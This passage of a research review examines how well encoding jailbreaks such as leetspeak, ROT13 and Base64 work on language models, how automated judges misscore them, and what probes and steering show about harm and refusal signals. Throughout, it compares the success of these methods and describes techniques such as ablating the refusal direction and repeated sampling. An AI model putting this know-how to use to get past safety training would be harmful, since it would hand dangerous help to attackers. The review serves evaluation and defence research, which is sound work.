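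An earlier judge wrongly rated Llama 3.1 8B as far more vulnerable than its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, with success rates of 40.8% and 16.8%. This judge was a simple program that looked for stock refusal phrases and counted almost everything else as a success. It recognized only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals in which the model had written "can't" with a curly one. At least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 supposed successes were refusals of this kind. The program also counted many confused attempts at decoding as successes. With Phi-4 as judge, the two models scored 18.4% and 17.2%, a difference well within chance.

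Punctuation caused much of the difference between the two Llama models in the first set of figures, though someone comparing them might have attributed it to Meta's safety training.

### Leetspeak on large commercial models

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 81 harmful requests. Their leetspeak was mild, replacing mainly vowels. They scored each reply 0 for a full refusal, 1 or 2 for a partial leak, and 3 for a full answer, then expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum.

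| Form of the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain English | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
| Leetspeak | 6.6% | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Euphemisms in plain English | 16.5% | 15.2% | 34.2% |

Leetspeak scored lower than the plain request on all three models. Out of a maximum of 243 points across 81 requests, GPT-5 fell from 18 to 16, Claude from 18 to 13, and Gemini from 52 to 36. Only Gemini's drop is large enough to suggest that leetspeak made refusal more likely. For GPT-5 and Claude, the safer conclusion is that it made no difference.

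Dhahbi and Thimmaraju think the models have learned to treat altered spelling as a sign of evasion. Their printed example supports this for a related trick. When the user split a request into pieces, Claude remarked on the attempt and refused. They don't print an equivalent reply to leetspeak.

Euphemisms roughly doubled the score on GPT-5 and Claude, and raised it by more than half on Gemini. This fits the theory that refusal depends partly on familiar wording, but suggests that leetspeak doesn't hide that wording well. These models apparently respond to "h0rn" much as they do to "horn", whereas a different word can change their response. A euphemism may also make a request vaguer, in which case the score overstates the harm of a partial answer.

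*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) reports that other encodings that follow a fixed rule had an average success rate of 11.0% across four models, compared with 10.0% for plain requests. This average does not suggest a general weakness, though a single encoding can still work well on a particular model, as GPT-4o's results in *SORRY-Bench* show.

Decoding can cause a different problem when a model is one part of a larger system. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) reports tests of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two other models in August and September 2025. It describes a recurring failure in which one stage works out the intent of a disguised text and later stages treat that intent as authorized without checking it again. Schwarz recommends that a system treat decoded text as untrusted until it has classified the text again.

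### Whether stronger models are more exposed

GPT-4o's results in *SORRY-Bench* fit the idea that a model becomes more vulnerable as it learns to read more encodings. But reading an encoding isn't enough by itself to make a model vulnerable, since Claude 2 could read ASCII in 2023 without answering harmful requests written in it.

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* compares models released over a longer period. Its more effective attacks used another language model to rewrite the request as mathematics, which is much harder for the target model to understand than leetspeak. These attacks succeeded 21–45% of the time against Vicuna 13B, an early open model, 50–60% against GPT-4o mini, and 13–32% against GPT-5. The paper suggests that Vicuna resisted comparatively well because it was weak at mathematics. Attack success rose and then fell across the three models, as in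 the invented example of the weak, middling and strong models.

GPT-5's rates were lower, but the mathematically encoded requests were still 5 to 13 times as likely to succeed as the plain ones, of which it answered only 2.5%. Better safety training seems to have lowered both rates without making them equal.

A model's size is a poor guide to how easily it can be jailbroken. Niloy and Rahaman ranked their seven models by number of parameters and by success rate over all five prompt families, and found a correlation of −0.64. Larger models tended to be safer, but a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). With only seven models, it would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold. For the obfuscation prompts alone, the same calculation on their published rates gives about −0.19. The models also range only from 3 to 14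 billion parameters and come from five developers with different approaches to safety. Mistral 7B answered nearly half of the direct requests, while Llama 3.2 3B, less than half its size, answered 4%.

Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba with step-by-step reasoning that users can switch on or off without retraining the model.

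| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The two larger models were much safer than the two smaller ones. Reasoning raised the unsafe rate at every size, though the increase for the largest model could be due to chance. These tests didn't isolate encoded requests, where reasoning could also help the model decode the text. But it could help the model notice what it has decoded too, as in OpenAI's example of o1 refusing a ROT13 request.

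Many smaller models still can't decode the harder encodings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped ROT13 from its tests because none of its models, including Qwen2.5 32B, could decode it. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either.

A stronger model may refuse more often and still do more harm when a jailbreak succeeds. Zhu and colleagues found that when weaker Claude models answered encoded questions badly, they had often failed to decode the questions, which stronger models could do.

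## Experiments on answer quality and on how success is scored

An attack success rate depends on what the judge counts as a success. The loosest rule counts every reply that isn't a refusal. This is often good enough for requests in plain English, because a model that reads a request and doesn't refuse it will usually answer it. The rule is unreliable for encoded requests, because a model can reply without refusing and still give the user nothing useful.

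### Replies that neither refuse nor help

The model may misread an encoded request and answer a different question. Souly and colleagues give a harmless example, a physics question in ROT13 that asked GPT-4 whether a step-up transformer can step up (A) voltage, (B) energy, both or neither. GPT-4 misread the first two options as (A) current and (B) voltage, and chose B. Its physics was right, but its answer was wrong because option B in the original question was energy. If the request had been harmful, a judge looking only for refusals would have counted a reply like this as a successful jailbreak.

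The model may also decode the request and stop there, as if decoding were the whole task. Or it may reply in encoded text that the judge can't read. A program that detects refusals by searching for "I cannot" will miss "V pnaabg", the same words in ROT13, and record the refusal as a success. The software for Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT test includes a function that decodes replies, which avoids this mistake.

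Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Souly and colleagues looked at replies that got full marks from a GPT-4 judge and zero from people. One was in Base64 and, once decoded, only repeated the user's request in fragments. In other cases the judge decoded the reply correctly and noted that it contained nothing damaging, but gave it full marks anyway because it sounded enthusiastic.

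### Scoring a reply for usefulness

StrongREJECT grew out of an attempt to replicate an earlier paper, which had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic and printed the alarming opening of one reply. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) describes sending the same request and getting a similar opening, but the rest of the reply was too vague to help anyone. Its steps amounted to planning, gathering materials and testing.

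The team then wrote and collected 313 harmful requests that models normally refuse and that have specific, checkable answers, which makes it easier to tell whether a model answered the question. They left out vague requests, including one about making a bomb, which a model could answer with a recipe for a bath bomb.

A judge model reads the original request in plain English alongside the reply. It decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

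score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness converts to 0.25 and 0.75, so it scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a cheerful reply with no content.

The formula has two limitations that matter for encoded requests. A confident answer with a wrong detail can still score well, because the formula measures how convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct. The judge is also instructed to count a reply with no relevant content as a refusal, so a model that misreads ROT13 scores 0, the same as one that reads it and declines. The score measures how much help an attacker got, so distinguishing these cases requires a separate label for misreadings, like the ones Wei and colleagues and Maddula used.

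Souly and colleagues tested 37 methods, including vowel removal and ROT13 but not leetspeak, on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which had safety training. The best methods used a second language model to rewrite or argue for the request in ordinary language. All the other methods, including vowel removal and ROT13, averaged 0.37 or less on GPT-4o.

An earlier version of the study, with 346 requests and 27 methods, did include leetspeak. On GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, every method scored below 0.5 except one role-play prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ROT13 was among the lowest-scoring. So none of the three respellings was a strong jailbreak by this measure either.

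These averages are more precise than the 2023 counts because they cover more requests. At 90% confidence, the margin of error for an average score is at most 0.046 with 313 requests, compared with at most 0.145 with 32.

Choosing the best method for each request raised the average to at least 0.95 on all three models. As with Huang's combined rates, judge errors may have inflated this figure, particularly because the judge had instructions to give the higher rating when in doubt.

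### How judges compare with people

To check their judge, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 replies obtained with 17 jailbreak methods and treated the median rating as the correct score. The table compares some of the automated judges with the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

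| Judge | Average over-rating | Average error | Match with human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT instructions, given to GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank more effective jailbreaks slightly lower, though with only 17 methods the correlation of −0.39 could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that this scoring method doesn't help identify which jailbreak works best. Niloy and Rahaman's first judge was a program of this type, and it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes.

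The moderation filter's average error looks acceptable only because most replies were harmless and the filter rated nearly everything harmless. On replies that people rated at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.76.

Judges also make more mistakes on some kinds of reply than on others. In the earlier version of the study, two judges that gave only yes-or-no verdicts were prone to give full marks to worthless replies when the request had been in ROT13 or a rare language. This can reverse a comparison between encodings. If a jailbreak truly succeeds on a share *α* of requests, the share that the judge reports is

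reported rate = (hit rate × *α*) + (false alarm rate × (1 − *α*))

The hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge scores as successes, and the false alarm rate is the share of failures that it scores as successes. In an invented example, leetspeak really succeeds on 10% of requests and ROT13 on 5%, and the judge's hit rate is 90% for both. Its false alarm rate is 2% for leetspeak, where most failures are plain refusals, and 20% for ROT13, where many are confused replies. The measured success rates would then be about 11% for leetspeak and 24% for ROT13, so the weaker jailbreak would appear about twice as strong.

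### Two ways to measure the damage to answers

A jailbreak may also make a model's answers worse. Sending harmful requests to a safety-trained model can't isolate this effect, because a low score could come from refusal or from incompetence. Souly and colleagues removed refusal from the experiment in two ways.

First, they sent the same 313 harmful requests to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B that its developers had trained to answer harmful questions. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, a jailbreak could change its score only by changing how well it answered. Most jailbreaks lowered the score, and those that safety-trained models refused least tended to lower it most.

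In the earlier version of the study, Dolphin scored nearly 0 on ROT13 and Base64 because it couldn't decode them. It often wrongly decoded Base64 text as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and in one reply it described getting this by undoing a shift of 13. Asking for the answer as a Wikipedia article also lowered the score somewhat, even though Dolphin understood that instruction.

The second experiment used harmless questions, which a safety-trained model has no reason to refuse. The researchers gave GPT-4o 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects, both in plain form and with the jailbreaks applied. GPT-4o answered 75% of the plain questions correctly, and nearly every jailbreak lowered its accuracy. Bowen and colleagues report that every variant of Base64 reduced it to below 15%.

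Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of the Base64 replies probably contained no usable answer. In the earlier version of the experiment, for example, GPT-4 decoded a Base64 question and correctly identified the answer as A, but it lost the mark because the Base64 it wrote for its final choice decoded to S.

For ROT13, the available figure comes from that earlier experiment, on 168 questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 35%, even after the researchers left out replies with no valid choice. A rough calculation suggests how much of this was misreading. Suppose GPT-4 understood a share *q* of the questions and got 78% of those right, and guessed on the rest. Then

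0.78*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*) = 0.35

which gives *q* ≈ 0.19. On that assumption, GPT-4 understood only about one question in five. It had decoded about half of the ordinary sentences that McCoy and colleagues gave it, but exam questions are longer and contain more technical terms, and one wrong word can change the answer. The calculation is crude, since a half-read question still gives some help. It does suggest that most of the ROT13 penalty was a failure to read, with little left over for any effect on reasoning.

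Overall, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal also damaged answers the most, a pattern Bowen and colleagues call a "willingness-capabilities tradeoff". For encodings, I think part of this pattern comes from how the experiment measured willingness.

The researchers searched the replies of the three safety-trained models for refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as willing. If a model can't read Base64 and produces gibberish, its reply therefore counts as willing but gets low marks for competence. An encoding the model can't read can thus appear to show the supposed trade-off between willingness and competence, even though the model is no more willing to help.

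### One attack, three success rates

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed how much the measured success of a jailbreak can depend on the judge. They tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), with 50 harmful requests each. They scored the replies in three ways: by searching for refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with a larger model, Qwen3 30B, that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives the average success rate over the three small models for some of the jailbreak methods.

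| Method | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive arguments | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| A nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight methods under the first two judges and last under the third. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by the loosest rule and in 4 by the strictest. The researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because Vicuna treated translation as the task.

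The study tested no ciphers, so the 93-point gap is not an estimate of how far anyone has overstated the success of leetspeak or ROT13. The same mistake should occur with ciphers, because a model can stop after decoding a message just as it can stop after translating a sentence. How often this happens presumably depends on how well the model reads the encoding, so the overstatement should be worst for encodings that a model can only partly read, and small for leetspeak on a model that reads it like ordinary English. The 2023 counts avoid the problem because Wei and colleagues read the replies themselves and required a harmful answer to be on topic.

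The three judges can't be ranked consistently from lenient to strict. The classifier found no successes for the science-fiction story, while Qwen3 30B found 56 out of 150. On Vicuna, Qwen3 30B counted the persuasive arguments as successful on all 50 requests, while the search for refusal phrases counted only 46, possibly because some harmful replies included an apology or a warning.

Nobody had checked Qwen3 30B against human ratings as a judge, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the original StrongREJECT judge doesn't transfer to a different model. Qwen3 30B had also generated the persuasive arguments that it later judged. The translation result is more secure than the others because the researchers' own reading of the replies supports it.

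### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Many studies count a request as answered if any of several attempts succeeds. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a particular request. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 1%), the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and about 98% for 400, even though the jailbreak is equally effective on every attempt.

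Putting an average success rate into this formula would be a mistake. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is again 1%, but 90 attempts would succeed on about 84% of the first half and none of the second, or 42% overall instead of the 60% the formula gives.

The formula also applies only if repeated attempts can turn out differently. Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which resending the same ROT13 request will mostly produce the same reply. Their counts therefore roughly measure success on a single attempt, and a user of a service with a higher temperature would have more chances to succeed.

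Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition without any jailbreak. They sent each of the 50 plain requests 100 times to Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one attempt per request, none of the three judges had found a success. With 100 attempts, the search for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of requests, and Qwen3 30B for 50%.

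Some of those successes could again be accumulated judge errors, since a false alarm rate of only 1% per reply would produce a false success for about 63% of requests. The 50% figure would therefore mean little by itself, but an informal reading of the replies put the rate at about 42% and mostly matched Qwen3 30B's verdicts on which ones were harmful. Llama 2 seems to have given harmful answers to a good share of plain requests when asked often enough.

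A fair test of an encoding therefore compares it with the unencoded request over the same number of attempts. Huang's combined rates lacked this baseline.

The number of attempts can change which method looks best. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate with up to 25 attempts, while the science-fiction story had 32% with one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method five attempts, the story led by 66% to 16%. That change also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

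### Whether the penalty will last

The ROT13 penalty on GPT-4 and Dolphin is a poor guide to current models. If most of it came from misreading, it should shrink as models learn to read the cipher. In the calculation above, a model that understood every question would return to 78%. This is an inference from the older results, but it is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' comparison of Claude models, in which the stronger Opus 4.6 had a much smaller average loss than Haiku 4.5. Their average covers many kinds of jailbreak, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ROT13.

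A low StrongREJECT score from 2024 is weak evidence that ROT13 is harmless today, since the score was low partly because models couldn't follow the request.

Some of the penalty may remain when the model must also answer in code, because it can make encoding errors like the stray S. A small penalty may also remain for vowel removal, because even a stronger model sometimes has to guess the missing letters.

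## Measurements inside the models

A model that refuses a harmful request in ROT13 may have decoded it and recognized the harm, or it may refuse anything in ROT13. The reply often looks the same in both cases, but if the model's weights are public, researchers can look for the difference in its internal activations.

### What researchers can read

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. Each token's list also draws on the tokens before it, so the activations at the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole request.

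Probes are classifiers that take these activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the score depends on how far the activations extend in that direction. Researchers can also find a direction by averaging the activations for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones.

Steering adds a direction *v* to the model's activations *h* while it runs, so the model continues with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. A probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may never use. If steering along a direction changes the reply in the expected way, that is evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

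The logit lens gives a rough view of the words that can be read from a model's activations before the last layer. A model normally converts activations into a prediction of the next token after its last layer, and the logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier one. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the results can be unreliable, especially in early layers, because those layers aren't trained for this conversion. It treats the results as a sign of what can be decoded from the activations, not as direct causal evidence.

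### English words in the middle layers

In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues asked three small open models to write 15 common words in ten ciphers without reasoning first. They then applied the logit lens to prompts the models answered correctly. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote "water" in leetspeak as "w4t3r", the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24, began to break into pieces at layer 28, and became leetspeak only in the last two layers. When the models translated from a cipher into English, the whole English word appeared at once, with no sign of letter-by-letter decoding.

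Most of this evidence concerns models writing in a cipher after the prompt had given the word or its definition in plain English, whereas a jailbreak depends on the model reading the cipher. Llama and Gemma wrote no ROT13 words correctly, so their results come from easier encodings.

Fang and Marks (2025) provide stronger evidence on ROT13 in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 85,500 converted examples to write its reasoning in ROT13, then asked it 50 two-step questions. The logit lens often showed the English word that the model was about to write in ROT13, most clearly around layer 58. However, the model was writing ROT13 rather than reading a user's request in it. Fang and Marks also point out that their light retraining may have left the original model's English processing largely intact.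 A model that learned ROT13 in another way might process it differently.

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models read text in which a cipher replaces whole tokens, so that "school" might always become "apple". The model sees worked examples and can try to infer the rule. In the control, each occurrence gets a random replacement, so there is no rule to find. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative with 72.3% accuracy under the consistent cipher and 64.7% in the control.

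Fang and colleagues then used the logit lens just before each replaced word. As Llama saw more examples, its deeper layers began ranking the replacement above the original word. The control showed no such trend. They call the evidence "promising, albeit weak". A simpler explanation than decoding is that a consistent replacement appears many times in the prompt, and models tend to predict recurring words. Decoding may not explain the accuracy gain either, because if "today" always stands for "love", a model can learn that reviews containing "today" are positive without recovering "love". This cipher also leaves tokens whole, whereas leetspeak and ROT13 break them up.

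When a model can't read a cipher at all, its activations seem to contain little sign of harm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested harm probes on Llama 3.1 with five character-level ciphers, including one that swaps neighbouring characters. The probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study concludes that the probes had nothing to detect because the model couldn't interpret the ciphers.

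### Ciphers and less common languages

Gross and colleagues also compared the average representations of prompts in ten ciphers and 16 natural languages, using Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The ciphers grouped together, away from German, French, Spanish and Japanese. Several languages that are less common in training text, including Inupiaq, Amharic and Kalaallisut, were close to the ciphers, particularly ROT13.

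Steering showed a similar connection. The researchers built a ROT13 direction from pairs of encoded and plain sentences and added it to Llama 3.1 8B. The model then gave some of its answers in languages such as Swahili, Welsh and Somali. Directions built from shifts of 7 and 21 often made the smaller Llama write in ROT13 or a shift of 3 instead, which fits the earlier evidence that models have learned the well-known shifts best. Steering had little effect on Qwen and Gemma until it was strong enough to make their output mostly random.

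If a model processes ciphers much as it does rare languages, the same gap in safety training could make it vulnerable to both. But the experiment didn't measure refusal, and Llama 3.1 8B could neither write ROT13 here nor read it in the tests by Handa and colleagues. The model's activations for ROT13 may resemble those for Inupiaq simply because both are unfamiliar to it. Tokenizers also tend to split both into short pieces, which could make the activations similar whatever the text means.

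### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model that understands an encoded request still has to recognize that the request is harmful and then refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction that controls refusal in each of several open chat models, and disabled refusal by editing the weights to remove it. They acknowledge that the direction's meaning is unclear and say it might represent "harm" or "danger". *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that activations align less with this direction when the prompt is a jailbreak. That alone doesn't show whether the model missed the harm or noticed it and answered anyway.

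Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In a post with the same title, they explain that the difference depends on where they read the activations. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped requests by whether they were harmful, while at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped requests by whether the model went on to refuse. A harmful request that the model answered could therefore be grouped with harmful requests at the first position and with accepted requests at the second.

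To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence because the refusal direction promotes refusal words and "No" is close to being one, so the model might have answered "No" even if its judgement had changed.

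Jailbreaks differ in which signal they weaken. *HARC* compared three:

| Jailbreak | How it works | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAN | Role play | intact | suppressed |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in a coding task | suppressed | suppressed |

CodeAttack is the closest of the three attacks to an encoding, and its prompts looked much like harmless ones inside the model. This would be consistent with the model failing to recognize harm, but CodeAttack changes the task as well as the text, so the result may not apply to leetspeak or ROT13. With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong once the model had started its answer, apparently too late to stop it.

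In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) collected 25 kinds of jailbreak, including leetspeak and vowel removal but not ROT13. Their main analysis of activations covered only the most effective kinds, which included neither respelling. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal, but a larger drop didn't reliably mean more success. On Qwen1.5 14B, one role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with a comparatively small drop.

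Ball and colleagues measured harm mainly at the marker that ends the user's turn, where Zhao and colleagues later located refusal. Some of the drop in measured harm may therefore have been a drop in the refusal signal. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead, the pattern was weaker on most models.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* ran a causal test with encoded requests. It pruned (removed) weights involved in producing harmful answers from two Qwen2.5 models, then sent the models 150 harmful requests in Base64. The share of replies with a harmfulness score above 0.3 fell from 20.9% to 2.0% on the 14-billion-parameter model and from 17.8% to 3.1% on the 32-billion-parameter model. Harmful answers to Base64 requests thus seem to rely on some of the same weights as other harmful answers, but pruning could also have lowered the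 scores by making the models worse at reading Base64.

### Thirty-five jailbreak methods on 300 requests

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested 35 jailbreaks, including all three respellings. They wrote 300 harmful requests in plain form and in each of the 35 jailbreak forms, then sent the resulting 10,800 prompts to five open models. They then trained probes to predict from the last token of each prompt whether the jailbreak would succeed.

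The respellings had mixed results as jailbreaks. The table shows whether each one succeeded more or less often than the plain request, based on the order of the bars in the published charts.

| Model | Success over all prompts | Leetspeak | Vowel removal | ROT13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | more | less | less |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | more | more | less |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | less | less | less |
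| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | less | less | less |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | more | more | less |

Some of these differences are probably tiny, especially on the models that rarely answered anything harmful. ROT13 ranks more consistently, in the bottom third of the methods on every model. Small models usually can't read ROT13, so its low rank probably reflects failed decoding more than caution.

The best probes predicted success with over 80% accuracy on three models and at least 70% on the other two when tested on the kinds of jailbreak they were trained on. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, and individual results were often worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. ROT13 wasn't successful enough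 to be among the ten, so these tests don't show whether it has its own internal signature.

Ball and colleagues found that subtracting the direction for one kind of jailbreak stopped most other kinds from working too. On average, no more than 14% of previously successful attempts still succeeded, compared with 57–71% after subtracting a random direction. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible because a strong enough push towards refusal could stop many jailbreaks that work in different ways. Detecting a new jailbreak with a probe is harder, since the probe must recognize the particular way that jailbreak works.

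Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models. The most effective kind, a small neural network, raised the average rate of harmful compliance from 21% to 41% when they steered towards jailbreak success and lowered it to 4.8% when they steered away. What the probes detect therefore affects the models' behaviour. But the test used only plain English requests, so it doesn't show what happens when a model reads leetspeak.

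### Refusals that don't track harm

A model that can read altered text and refuses a harmful request may be refusing for some reason other than the harm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested this by encoding harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They replaced letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets, a method similar to leetspeak, and the four models could decode 88–98% of the resulting text. The table shows the share that each model refused of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

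| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Look-alikes, harmful | Look-alikes, harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Under the encoding, Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Testing only harmful requests would miss this, because all four models look similarly safe on them. The prompts also said that the text was encoded, and on two of the models that wording removed the distinction between harmful and harmless requests even when the text was plain. The result also varied with the encoding. When requests were written in bold mathematical letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful ones and 41% of harmless ones.

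This makes refusals in earlier experiments harder to interpret. In 2023, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful leetspeak request but answered the harmless unicorn question. That answer shows that it didn't refuse all leetspeak, but not how often it would have refused other harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried to explain their own results with probes but withdrew the attempt.

### Probes trained on plain text

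A probe can fail on altered text that the model still interprets correctly. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe on ordinary messages to Llama 3.1 8B and set it to flag no more than 1% of harmless ones. It caught 97.4% of malicious messages, but 85.4% when they contained an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors each, mostly near the end of the message.

The typos changed the activations sharply at the mistyped token, but the change mostly faded within about ten tokens. Reading the activations a few tokens later recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. When every second word had a typo, which is more like leetspeak, even the sturdier probes that read the whole message lost about 3.8 percentage points. David and colleagues also cite an experiment in which altering only the harmful keywords reduced probe accuracy from about 95% to 80%.

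A probe trained on plain English may give a ROT13 request a low harm score either because the model didn't recognize the harm or because it represented the harm in a way the probe doesn't detect. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to train probes on encoded text as well, including harmless examples in the same encoding so that the probes don't just learn to detect ROT13. They would also need to steer the model and see whether its replies change.

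Such a test requires a model that can read the cipher, which rules out most of the small models in these studies. DeepSeek-R1 is a better candidate because its weights are public and it could usually read ROT13 in *CipherBank*. Researchers could give it the same requests in plain English and ROT13, keep the requests it decodes correctly, and compare the harm and refusal signals. If the harm signal were present but the refusal signal missing, strengthening the refusal direction should restore refusal. If both were missing, researchers would learn more by adding the harm direction and checking whether the model then refuses.

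## Tests of defences in training and in filters

Another way to test an explanation is to change the defences and see whether encoded requests still get through. If they get through because safety training or a filter doesn't cover the encoding, adding that coverage should stop them. The test also needs harmless requests in the same encoding, because a defence that simply blocks all ROT13 would also stop every ROT13 jailbreak.

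A defence can also work without revealing why a jailbreak succeeds. For example, a filter that checks a model's answers can stop harmful ones whatever led the model to write them.

### Decoding a request and then refusing it

OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to train o1, the model that decoded a ROT13 request in its reasoning and refused it. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI taught o1 the rules directly, in four steps:

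1. It trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gave a model a set of requests together with the relevant rules and collected answers whose reasoning referred to those rules. It then deleted the rules from the prompts.
3. It trained the reasoning model on these examples, so that the model learned to recall the rules and apply them without having them in the prompt.
4. It used reinforcement learning, in which another model with access to the rules scored the answers.

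This could help with ciphers even if the training included none. Once o1 has written out the decoded request in its reasoning, it has the same English sentence as in a plain request, so what it learned from plain requests should apply.

In the published example, o1 objected to both the content of the request and its encoding, which it treated as a trick. A model that objected only to the encoding would also refuse harmless encoded puzzles.

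OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT's jailbreaks and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It reports that o1 balanced refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless questions better than the other models did. XSTest's questions are in ordinary English, so the results don't show whether o1 would answer a harmless question in ROT13. In its summary of the results, OpenAI gives one score for all the jailbreaks together and doesn't say whether the training data included encoded requests.

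The summary reports strong generalization to safety scenarios unlike those in training. If this extends to ciphers, developers may not need to train models on refusals in every encoding, provided the model decodes the text before it answers.

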